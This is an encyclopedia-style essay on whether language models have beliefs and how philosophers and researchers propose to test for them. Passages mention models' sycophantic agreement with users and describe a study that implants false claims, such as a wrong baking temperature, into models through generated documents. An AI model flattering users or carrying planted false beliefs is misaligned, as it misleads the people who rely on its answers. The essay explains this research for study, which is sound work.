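# Criteria and tests for belief in language models

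## Language models, belief and the problem of testing for it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their users readily say that a chatbot thinks the shop closes at six or knows that Paris is in France. Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude such remarks attribute to the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. This covers considered views as well as ordinary beliefs that a person never voices, such as that she has a head or that a mug is on the desk. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether any state of a language model counts as a belief, and about how to find out.

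The dispute matters to engineers who test whether models lie. Deception means knowingly misleading someone, so they must first establish what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that the usual definitions of deception, scheming and sycophancy (agreeing with a view because the user holds it, whether or not it is true) all refer to a model's beliefs and intentions. If models have neither, no model behavior meets those definitions.

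### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A network trained on thousands of sentences about France comes to assign "France" a high probability after "Paris is in", without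 anyone entering that fact by hand.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably, so developers train it further. They show it sample conversations, then have people rank alternative replies and adjust the weights towards the kind of reply that people prefer. For recent models they add tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass its tests, and reinforce the outputs that lead to a correct result. Models trained this way write out a stretch of working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Training therefore rewards likely continuations, replies that people approve of and results that pass a check, and any of these rewards may explain why a model produces a true sentence.

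After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes a text, change from one conversation to the next. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how each token becomes a list of numbers that passes up through the layers of the network, with each layer adding something to it. A mechanism called attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Given "Michael Jordan plays", attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Higher layers combine the two and retrieve what the weights associate with that man, and attention carries the result on to "plays", where the network predicts "basketball" as a likely next token. The program draws one token from the final probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The draw usually involves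 some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

Some critics infer from this description that prediction is all a model does, which would rule out belief without any experiment. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later stages of training, and it rests on mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Their reply leaves open whether models have beliefs but gives no reason to think they do. Finding such a reason requires some idea of what a belief does.

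### What a belief does

Functionalists define each kind of mental state by its causes and effects, building on the way people ordinarily explain action. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. Neither the belief nor the desire would move her without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to hard drives, which can be made of plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as they interact with the computer in the right way. Because a functionalist definition does not mention neurons, one can sensibly ask whether a machine satisfies it.

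The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that functionalists often treat as characteristic of belief. The table applies them to Sydney and gives a possible counterpart for a language model.

| Relation | Sydney | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference produces the belief | She hears that the shopping has come and knows that her flatmate always puts the beer in the fridge | A user's message contains those two facts and never says where the beer is; later outputs place it in the fridge |
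| Perception produces the belief | She opens the door and sees bottles | A photograph of the open fridge changes the outputs in the same way |
| Belief and desire together produce an intention | She wants a beer and sets off for the kitchen | With the task of finding a guest a drink, the model directs the guest, or a household robot, to the fridge |
| The belief leads to sincere assertion | Her flatmate asks whether there is any beer, and she says yes | A user asks, and the model outputs "yes" |

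The match is loosest in the third row. A user or developer usually supplies the goal, and whether such a goal amounts to a desire is a separate question. The table also leaves out the surprise Sydney feels if she opens the fridge and finds it empty. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts such feelings among the dispositions that make up a belief, along with dispositions to act and to draw conclusions. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he proposes a thinner notion for machines called "belief*", which covers the pattern of outputs and inferences without any commitment to conscious experience. He expects people to drop the asterisk and say "belief". Experiments on models in effect test for something close to belief*, since researchers have no agreed way to detect experience in a machine.

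Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters what produces the pattern. Schwitzgebel's view is that it does not. An alien with a wholly different interior believes that there is beer in the fridge if it is robustly disposed to act, infer and feel as Sydney does. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor require an inner state that carries the content "there is beer in the fridge" and is available for reasoning and planning. If Schwitzgebel is right, enough well-chosen questions could in principle settle whether a model has a belief*. A representationalist will also want to find the state in the model's activations. Researchers look for it there with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property such as truth from the activations.

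No single act reveals a belief. Sydney may believe there is beer in the fridge but stay on the sofa because she is not thirsty, or tell her flatmate there is none because she wants the last bottle. Someone with no view about the beer may walk to the fridge for milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A person's actions depend on all her beliefs and desires together, so a test for one belief has to control for the others or vary them.

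With a language model, it is also unclear what the believer would be. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is one set of weights, from the instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context window (the text the network is currently processing). Beckmann and Butlin add the persona, a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that one set of weights can take on in many conversations. The weights presumably store the fact that Paris is in France, but only an instance that has processed a user's message about the shopping could believe that there is beer in that user's fridge. Smolin and Wilder have run an experiment that distinguishes the model from the instance.

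### Why asking is not enough

The obvious way to test whether a language model believes something is to ask it. If the model outputs "Paris is in France", it may do so because it has that belief, meaning that some state of the model plays the role described in the table. But at least three other explanations fit the same output.

The model may have memorised the sentence, which occurs so often in the training text that the model could produce it much as it completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's imaginary machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up stored replies in a giant database. Language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can store only a limited amount of that data word for word. It is still reasonable to suspect that a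 model has memorised a sentence as common as this one.

The model may also be playing a role. Pre-training text contains many kinds of speakers, and a model that can continue an encyclopedia can also continue a novel in which Paris belongs to another country. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model's beliefs change easily with context and that models readily interpret the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. This complicates the fridge experiment. A researcher who types "there is beer in the fridge" wants to give the model information, but the same words could open a short story, and the model might produce the same outputs in both cases.

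The last explanation is that training has given the model a tendency to please. A user writes "Paris is in France, isn't it?" and the model agrees. Raters may prefer replies that agree with them, and developers then train models towards what raters prefer. Beckmann and Butlin describe some evidence of a mechanism. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that correspond to sycophancy and other traits, and showed that researchers can use such directions to predict and control shifts in a model's personality during further training.

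A researcher can separate these explanations by changing the question. A memorised sentence does not help a model say which currency a traveller will need on landing in Paris. A model playing a part should drop the claim when the story ends, and one that answers to please should change its answer if the user insists that Paris is in Belgium. In *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), Schwitzgebel tried something of this kind on GPT-4. He suggested that Nice was the capital of France, and the model contradicted him. It also used the right answer when it proposed destinations for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element stands two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The reply first gave iron, with the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt.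 Cobalt is correct, so a marker who looked only at the last line would have passed the reply. Both models are old now, and newer ones may well do better on the chemistry, but a correct final answer can still hide contradictions.

Memorisation and belief can also overlap. A child who learns the capitals of Europe by rote usually comes to believe what she recites, so memorisation can lead to belief as well as substitute for it. If a sentence is frequent in the training data, researchers therefore still have to check what else the model does with it to tell whether the model believes it.

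### Criterion and measure

A criterion is a condition that belief has to meet, while a measure is what an experiment records. One candidate criterion is that someone who believes there is beer in the fridge also draws the obvious conclusions, such as that the beer is cold. A measure might be the share of two hundred inference questions to which a model gives the expected answer. Philosophers have published lists of criteria, including one in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). Arguments about whether a list is right are easy to confuse with arguments about whether a particular experiment measures what is on it. Cognitive scientists know this problem as the gap between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular test.

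Research on another mental capacity shows that tests can err in both directions. In a false-belief task, a story character holds a mistaken view, and the subject has to predict what the character will do. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on published versions of these tasks. But those tasks had probably been in its training text. When another team wrote new ones, GPT-4 scored above chance but about 10 percentage points below people, so the published tasks had overstated its ability.

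In one classic false-belief task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. Pi and colleagues (2025) analysed such errors and found that many disappeared once the text stated that the character could see inside the bag. For those items, the modified task had partly measured knowledge about transparent bags. Similarly, a model that fails to conclude that the beer is cold may lack the belief that it is in the fridge, or may only lack the belief that fridges keep things cold.

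A defender of language models could misuse this argument by blaming every failure on the test. Pi and colleagues show how to avoid this. They identified the missing premise, supplied it, and checked whether the errors went away.

Degrees of belief, or credences, pose a separate measurement problem. Millière and Buckner summarise an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that all three common methods are unreliable. A researcher can ask the model how likely it is, from 0 to 1, that there is beer in the fridge, but the number it gives depends partly on the random sampling of tokens. She can ask a hundred times whether there is beer and count the yeses, but the count depends on sampling settings that the user chooses. Or she can read off the probability of the token "yes", but this has no settled relation to confidence that there is beer, because the model could have given the same answer with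 "yep" or "there should be".

Smolin and Wilder start from the same difficulty and do not identify belief with any one answer. Suppose a model says there is a 60 per cent chance of beer, then refuses a bet that wins two euros if the beer is there and loses one if it is not. The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 euros, and anyone who cared only about expected gain would take the bet at any probability above one third. The model may have no credence here, or it may have one that one of the two answers expresses badly. To find out, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. For each case they inferred a single hidden number between 0 and 1, requiring the chance of each positive decision to rise with that number. If one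 number predicts a model's answers to questions left out of the inference, it is useful to describe the model as having a degree of belief.

For the most capable models it predicted them well. Those models' direct statements of probability were also a good measure, since one such statement had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. For weak models it had much less. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubt about reported numbers, at least for strong models, but the difference between models means that researchers need to recheck a measure before using it on another model. The results do not settle the worry about role-play. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything, and a model that consistently played a role through all sixteen questions would fit their analysis just as well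 as one that held the belief.

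## Lists of criteria that have been proposed

It is hard to tell whether a language model believes what it outputs or is consistently playing a role. The same difficulty arises with people, since someone who imagines being a famous actor may talk and act, for an afternoon, much like someone who believes it. Van Leeuwen (2014) starts from this puzzle in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*. He looks for features that separate ordinary factual belief from imagining, hypothesis and similar attitudes, in order to argue that many religious convictions differ in kind from the belief that dogs have noses.

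### Two lists for people

Acting on a claim is not enough to count as believing it. The philosopher Donald Davidson characterised beliefs by the actions they cause. For example, someone who wants coffee and believes there is a coffee shop two blocks up walks two blocks. David Velleman objected that imagining can cause actions in the same way. A boy whose mother is away may imagine that his teddy is her and hug it.

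Van Leeuwen therefore adds three marks. He calls the first practical setting independence, meaning that a factual belief guides behaviour in every setting where its content is relevant. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten (1996), adults pretended to have a picnic with children and then really bit into the Playdough standing in for a cookie. The children were startled, so they must have kept in mind throughout the game that it was Playdough. Their pretence that it was a cookie guided them only while they played.

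Factual beliefs also supply background for other attitudes. If you imagine Michelangelo's David falling off a boat, you imagine it sinking, because you believe that the statue is marble and that marble sinks. But you don't come to believe that the David is under water. Van Leeuwen calls this one-way relation cognitive governance, and argues that if imaginings also governed beliefs, people would lose track of what is real whenever they encountered fiction. This suggests looking at what language models add to a story from background knowledge. If a model continues a story in which a knight drops his sword in a lake, and writes that the sword sinks, the unstated fact that steel sinks is a better candidate for belief than anything in the plot.

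Van Leeuwen's remaining mark is evidential vulnerability. A factual belief tends to disappear, whether or not the person wants it to, when it conflicts with what she perceives, when she realises that it leads to a contradiction, or when it conflicts with other evidentially vulnerable beliefs. Someone who believes the bike is in the garage will stop believing it when she looks and finds it gone, and may also stop believing that Bryan is not using it. Part of his argument is that this vulnerability helps people survive, since someone who still believed that no hyenas were near after seeing fresh tracks would soon be eaten.

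Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives a broader list that includes behavioural dispositions (to act), cognitive dispositions (to draw conclusions) and phenomenal dispositions (to have conscious experiences such as surprise). Together they form a stereotype, a cluster of tendencies that people associate with the belief, as they associate stripes and four legs with tigers.

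Schwitzgebel's reason is that people attribute beliefs because they care what others will do, feel and infer. He imagines two friends who find plaid dungarees hideous. They act, feel and reason alike, but one has such unusual inner workings that somebody coins the word "schmelief" for that friend's state. People would then need a third word for what the friends have in common. He thinks this third word would be the useful one, and that "belief" should have had its meaning all along.

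*How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* proposes four conditions for a language model to have a belief*, which leaves out experience. A model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often says so when it is relevant to another answer, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and commonly states what plainly follows from it. A later paper by the same author adds that these tendencies should be fairly stable unless new evidence arrives. He judged that the models of early 2025 came close for common knowledge but did not generally meet the conditions. For instance, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes eggs above waffles.

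### Two lists for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from behaviour alone, because the standard ways of drawing out a person's credences depend on rewards. To learn whether someone thinks P more likely than Q, an economist can offer her a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and watch which she takes. To learn the exact credence, the economist can use a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a person who announces credence *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If her real credence is *p*, her expected payment is

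1 − *p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*²,

which is highest when *x* = *p*. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects 76 cents if she announces 0.6 and only 67 cents if she announces 0.9, so honesty pays. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could.

Researchers can read and alter every activation in a model and restart it from the same state as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output, and they set four criteria for it.

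- **Accuracy.** The beliefs that a probe decodes should mostly be true on questions where one expects the model to do well. If true beliefs do not help to explain the model's success, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. The authors considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well.
- **Coherence.** The beliefs should roughly obey logic and probability and survive rephrasing. The representation should also be rich, which means that it extends to logical combinations: if it covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should cover the two joined by "and". Without coherence, one could not say what the model takes the world to be like.
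- **Uniformity.** One method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Researchers could then read off beliefs on subjects where they do not know the answer.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, when it produces text. This follows the common view that beliefs guide action. In the authors' illustration, a researcher pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain, the representation was in use.

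When engineers try to change what a model believes, the model may merely repeat the new claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like one from ordinary pre-training, and measure it by three properties. Generality means that the model applies the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness means that the claim survives further reasoning and direct challenge. The third property is that the model represents the claim internally much as it represents true statements, because a model could repeat a claim that its activations still mark as false. By these measures, training on generated documents often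 produced deep beliefs, though not for claims that contradict basic science.

Meeting this standard shows that an implanted claim behaves like the model's other knowledge, but not whether that knowledge amounts to belief. The tests still weaken one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for examining a model's internals, which was that its behaviour is little more than probabilities over tokens, with no long-term planning. Slocum and colleagues could give a model tools and realistic tasks and check its work for signs of the implanted claim.

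### Where the lists agree

In the table, a dash means that a list has no matching criterion.

| What a belief should do | Schwitzgebel | Van Leeuwen | Herrmann and Levinstein | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide action or output | Behavioural dispositions | Practical setting independence | Use | Generality, in practical tasks |
| Support inferences | Cognitive dispositions | Cognitive governance | Part of use | Generality, in estimates and implications |
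| Agree with other beliefs | Few denials of what follows from it (for belief*) | Part of evidential vulnerability | Coherence | – |
| Give way to evidence | Stability only until new evidence arrives (for belief*) | Evidential vulnerability | Left open | – |
| Withstand challenge | Stability (for belief*) | – | – | Robustness |
| Have a suitable internal state | Rejected as a condition | – | Assumed throughout | Internal representations |
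| Be true in most cases | – | – | Accuracy | – |
| Take the same internal form across subjects | – | – | Uniformity | – |
| Involve conscious experience | Phenomenal dispositions | – | – | – |

Every list includes an effect on action and some role in inference. Only one includes accuracy, which makes sense because a single false belief is still a belief. Van Leeuwen says that factual beliefs can be false, and Slocum and colleagues deliberately implant false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein apply accuracy to a whole body of beliefs to find how they are represented. They compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining. Once they have a reliable decoding, they hope to use it to find false beliefs too.

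Practical setting independence is different from uniformity. Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge is setting independent if it guides what Sydney does at home, at work and in the middle of a game. Uniformity requires a system to encode truth in the same way for beliefs about different subjects, such as beer and prime numbers.

Robustness and evidential vulnerability are in tension. In one of the robustness tests, a second model correctly argues for four turns that the implanted claim is false. A model that gave in to a good argument would score lower on robustness while doing what Van Leeuwen expects of a believer. Schwitzgebel's condition that a belief stay stable until new evidence arrives reconciles the two, but a test that uses it has to distinguish evidence from mere insistence.

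### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

Schwitzgebel denies that any single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Just as a three-legged tiger is still a tiger, Sydney still believes there is beer in the fridge when she lies about it to her flatmate. Schwitzgebel excuses the lie because she keeps her other dispositions, such as being surprised if the beer turned out to be gone. If she said the same thing with no wish to hide anything and no misunderstanding, one would conclude that she did not realise the beer was there. When a person has only some of the dispositions, Schwitzgebel holds that sometimes neither "she believes it" nor "she does not" is quite right.

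Van Leeuwen words some of his definitions with "if and only if", but he treats the marks as a cluster, so a belief can have some of them without the others. Intuitive beliefs about physics, for example, seem to guide action in every setting and to govern imagination, but not to give way to evidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein call their criteria requirements, but they let a representation meet each one to a degree. They say that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Allowing degrees is sensible, because if belief required perfect coherence, people wouldn't have beliefs either. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much weight each criterion should get. Suppose one candidate representation is 95 per cent accurate and barely affects the output, while another is 75 per cent accurate and affects it strongly. All four lists require an effect on action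 and only one requires accuracy, which is some reason to prefer the second candidate.

A state that meets all four of their criteria may still not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a model might merely accept claims. Acceptance, as the philosopher Michael Bratman uses the term, means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a cook who cannot ask whether a guest is allergic to nuts may accept that the guest is allergic and leave nuts out. Such states affect what a system does, occur across subjects and fit together reasonably well, so they could meet much the same criteria as beliefs. Friedman and Duede distinguish acceptance from belief by varying the stakes and the evidence. If the guest were not coming to dinner, the cook would no longer accept that he was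 allergic, but would still believe it if the cook had believed it before.

Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that acceptance fails the criterion of use, which requires a role appropriate to belief. But this reply would put the notion of belief into one of the list's own criteria. Adding Van Leeuwen's first and last marks, which track the same differences in context and evidence, is simpler. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe models in many settings, and that probes are too coarse to make the distinction.

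### Usefulness and belief

Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation to play a belief-like role inside the model and also to be useful to the people who study it. An obvious objection is that whether something has a belief should not depend on whether anyone can make use of it. A castaway whose language nobody can decipher still believes that the tide is coming in. Uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way across domains, looks especially vulnerable to this objection because Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. A model that stored truths about cities and truths about numbers in unrelated ways would fail this requirement, however well it reasoned about both.

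They answer that usefulness does not replace a belief-like role, since a representation without that role would not be useful in the way they want. They also grant that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Better methods might find a pattern in the apparent disorder, in which case the same model could meet the requirement.

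This answer works if the list is a standard for measuring instruments. A model that fails uniformity may still have beliefs that a simple probe cannot read in general, so the failure is weak evidence against belief. Failure on use is much stronger evidence, because all four lists require a belief to affect action. Schwitzgebel's argument from the two friends also appeals to usefulness, but it leads him to set internal states aside. He asks what the word "belief" is useful for in everyday life, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein ask what helps a researcher interpret a particular kind of machine.

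### A thermostat and an encyclopedia

A thermostat that turns on the boiler whenever its sensor registers less than 19 degrees does well on three criteria for believing that the room is cold: accuracy, a simple version of use, and responding to evidence. Its readings are accurate, determine what it does, and change when the temperature changes. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions thermometers as a standard example of a thing that carries information, and the thermostat also acts on the information it carries.

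A thermostat fails richness, the part of coherence that concerns logical combinations. It has a state for "it is below 19 degrees" but none for "it is below 19 degrees and the window is open". It has no other attitudes for the temperature reading to guide, and it cannot infer that the pipes may freeze. It also fails uniformity, because it has only one subject. On a graded view, a thermostat that also monitored the windows and forecast the weather would come a little closer to belief but would still be very far from it.

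An online encyclopedia with a search function has the opposite strengths. It covers thousands of subjects in one format, and its editors keep its sentences mostly true and mostly consistent. A search for the capital of France returns the right sentence every time, which satisfies the first of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. The encyclopedia falls only slightly short on richness. Its search function can't evaluate "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", but a programmer could add a rule that marks a conjunction as true when the encyclopedia contains both halves.

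The encyclopedia fails the criterion of use. If someone edits its entry to put Paris in Belgium, a search for Paris will return the new sentence, but nothing else will change. The search function does not combine that sentence with others to work out which currency a visitor needs, and the articles on the euro and on French railways stay as they were. The umbrella test gives the same result. If someone rewrote the umbrella entry to state that umbrellas do not keep people dry, a search for "what to take in the rain" would still return that page, because it would still contain the word "rain". The encyclopedia also lacks evidential vulnerability, since its editors have to notice and correct its errors.

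The verdict could change if a language model did the searching. If the model read the altered entry and advised a traveller to leave the umbrella at home, it would be using the sentence to make a decision. The same criteria would then apply to the combined system as to any other model, including whether it still relied on the sentence after the conversation changed topic.

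## Whether model states aim at truth

Many philosophers hold that "belief aims at truth", meaning that beliefs are by nature sensitive to whether their content is true, somewhat as a thermostat's reading is sensitive to the temperature of a room. A mistaken encyclopedia entry lacks this sensitivity, since it stays the same until an editor notices the error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes aiming at truth as part of what a belief is, and as enough to distinguish belief from attitudes such as desire and imagining. A state is truth-directed if it forms, persists and disappears according to whether its content is true.

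Pre-training rewards a language model for predicting the next token of a false sentence as much as that of a true one. If belief has to aim at truth, a model might therefore have no beliefs even if it answered every question correctly.

### Williams and Velleman on the aim of belief

The phrase "aim at truth" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Deciding to Believe* (1973), he set aside religious and moral convictions and considered whether anyone can acquire a plain factual belief, such as that it is raining, just by deciding to. He thought the idea of believing at will made no sense, whereas people's inability to blush at will was merely a fact about human beings.

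Harvard's course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) sets out his reasoning. Suppose Sydney could make herself believe that there is beer in the fridge whether or not there was any, and knew that she could. She could hardly regard the result as a belief, since a belief is "something purporting to represent reality". One gap in the argument is that it may show that nobody can choose a belief regardless of the evidence, but leave open whether someone can choose one when the evidence is evenly balanced.

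*Believing Against the Evidence* points out that Williams offered the phrase "beliefs aim at truth" only as a rough summary of three claims: beliefs can be true or false, believing something is the same as believing it to be true, and "I believe it's raining" is a guarded way of asserting that it is raining. These claims do not distinguish belief from imagination. What someone imagines can also be true or false, and to imagine that there is beer in the fridge is to imagine that it is true that there is.

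David Velleman turned the phrase "belief aims at truth" into a definition of belief in his essay *On the Aim of Belief*, and later revised it with Nishi Shah. *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman 2005) begins by separating attitudes in which we treat a proposition as true from attitudes in which we treat it as something to be made true. Desiring and wishing belong to the second group. Believing, assuming and imagining all belong to the first, so something else must distinguish them from one another.

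Velleman did not think that behaviour could distinguish belief from imagining, partly because of his example of a boy with a teddy. Harvard's handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011) collects other cases, including one from David Hume. A man hangs at a great height in a metal cage he knows is secure, but he clings to the bars because he imagines falling and doesn't want to fall. One objection is that adults who imagine a bear on the seminar table do not run for the door. Velleman replied that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief cancels the effect of the imagining. *Imagination and the Motivational View of Belief* disputes his claim that believing and imagining motivate action in the same way, because "disposed to behave as if it were true" does not pick out any single role in producing action.

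Shah and Velleman instead distinguish attitudes by what sustains them. The table applies their distinction to four attitudes Sydney might have towards there being beer in the fridge.

| Attitude | What keeps it in place | If there is no beer |
|---|---|---|
| She believes it | Evidence that it is so | She is mistaken |
| She assumes it, to plan a party | Its usefulness for the planning | Her plan may fail, but she made no mistake in assuming it |
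| She imagines it, on a hot bus | Her enjoyment of the daydream | Nothing is wrong |
| She wishes for it | Her thirst | Her wish has not come true |

### Intention, mechanism and norm

Since Williams, philosophers have understood the aim in at least three ways, and each makes a different demand on a language model.

Taken most literally, the claim that belief aims at truth means that a believer intends to regard something as true only if it is. A juror weighing a witness's testimony may well have such an intention, and Shah and Velleman think that every judgement, meaning the mental act of affirming something, has an aim of this kind. But most beliefs arise through perception without any intention. If Sydney opens the fridge and sees bottles of beer, she believes the beer is there without intending to get this right. A theory that required such an intention would deny her that belief, so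 a model's lack of such intentions would not count against its having beliefs.

Velleman therefore allowed the aim to belong to a mechanism. On his account, part of a person controls whether she continues to regard a claim as true, and natural selection, education or both have shaped that part to ensure that she does so only if the claim is true. Sydney's eyesight and memory regulate her belief about the beer in this way. Such regulation for truth need not involve any thought about truth, so a machine could in principle have it.

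Regulation for truth is probably not enough for belief. The handout on Velleman gives an example from a critic named Rosen, in which a history teacher tells you to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. You include only what you think happened and drop any detail that turns out to be wrong, but you're still imagining. A chatbot could be in a similar position, because a developer can instruct it to play an accurate historian. Williams also thought belief required more than aiming at truth. He described a machine whose states aim at truth, rest on evidence and come out as assertions, but which has no will and so cannot assert anything insincerely. He would have granted it a primitive kind of knowledge but no beliefs. Language models differ from his machine in that they readily output sentences in a story that they contradict elsewhere, but this doesn't settle whether any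 of their other sentences are sincere.

Shah and Velleman add to the mechanism a norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Their argument starts from the idea that asking whether to believe something turns into asking whether it is true. If Sydney's flatmate tells her that there is beer and she wonders whether to believe it, her question at once becomes whether there is any. Whether she would like there to be beer has no bearing on the answer. Asking whether to *assume* that there is beer does not turn into the same question, since she might sensibly assume it for a plan while doubting it.

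No single strength of regulation for truth explains both this and wishful thinking. If a belief had to respond to evidence and nothing else, only the beer would matter to Sydney, but that definition would rule out beliefs influenced by wishful thinking, which people clearly have. If a belief only has to respond to evidence to some extent, wishful thinking is possible, but truth would be just one consideration among several when Sydney wonders what to believe. Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief contains the standard of correctness, which Sydney applies whenever she thinks of an attitude as a belief. When she forms a belief without thinking of it as one, her wishes can still affect it.

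In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that beliefs have a norm of their own. He accepts that people sometimes ought to adopt or avoid a belief, but traces this to general considerations such as moral and personal value. The dispute is hard to settle by studying models, because on Shah and Velleman's account the person who attributes the belief applies the norm. A user who calls a chatbot's answer a mistake may be applying that norm, but she would also call a misprint in a bus timetable a mistake without attributing a belief to the timetable. Their account also requires the state to be regulated for truth, at least to some extent, and researchers can investigate whether a model's states are.

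### The argument from training

The doubt about language models can now take the form of an argument with two premises.

1. A state is a belief only if some process regulates it for truth.
2. Training regulates the states of a language model for predicting text or winning approval, and not for truth.
3. Therefore no state of a language model is a belief.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) responds to two well-known arguments similar to this one. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to how they combine, without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued that a bare language model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model only models which words are likely to follow which. He allowed that such a model "knows" things, but only in the figurative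 sense that Wikipedia does.

Premise 1 is too strong if it means that only truth may influence a belief. Evolution may have disposed people to see predators that are not there, or to overestimate their own popularity. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, argue that the beliefs people pick up from fiction are also a problem for the idea that belief by its nature aims at truth. Velleman's answer to such cases is that mechanisms with other effects can help produce a belief, as long as truth-seeking mechanisms also govern it. For example, someone who overestimates her popularity may still lower her estimate when nobody comes to her party.

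Rosen's other objection to Velleman concerns a belief's history. Imagine a world that came into existence fifteen years ago, complete with people who see, remember and talk. Neither evolution nor a designer shaped their faculties to track truth, yet they seem to have beliefs. It is more plausible that their states count as beliefs because of how those states respond to the world now, though a defender of Velleman can insist that these people have no beliefs. If the more plausible view is right, what a model's developers rewarded is evidence about whether its states track truth, but does not settle it.

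With both corrections, premise 1 requires only that a belief respond to truth to some degree, which is all that Shah and Velleman require. But a weaker premise 1 needs a stronger premise 2, so to reach the conclusion, a critic must now show that a model's states do not respond to truth at all.

Goldstein and Levinstein grant the critics that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system may track the truth as a means to something else. It would be odd to infer that an investor who cares only about her returns has no beliefs about the companies she invests in, since she needs those beliefs to make money. Similarly, a model may need to distinguish true from false to predict text. For example, a model may never have processed the text "The bus leaves at 14:10 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at", and the surest way to predict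 its ending is to work out the arrival time.

Natural selection similarly rewards survival and reproduction rather than truth, but an accurate picture of the world helps with both. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. If rewarding something other than truth were enough to rule out belief, people would have no beliefs either.

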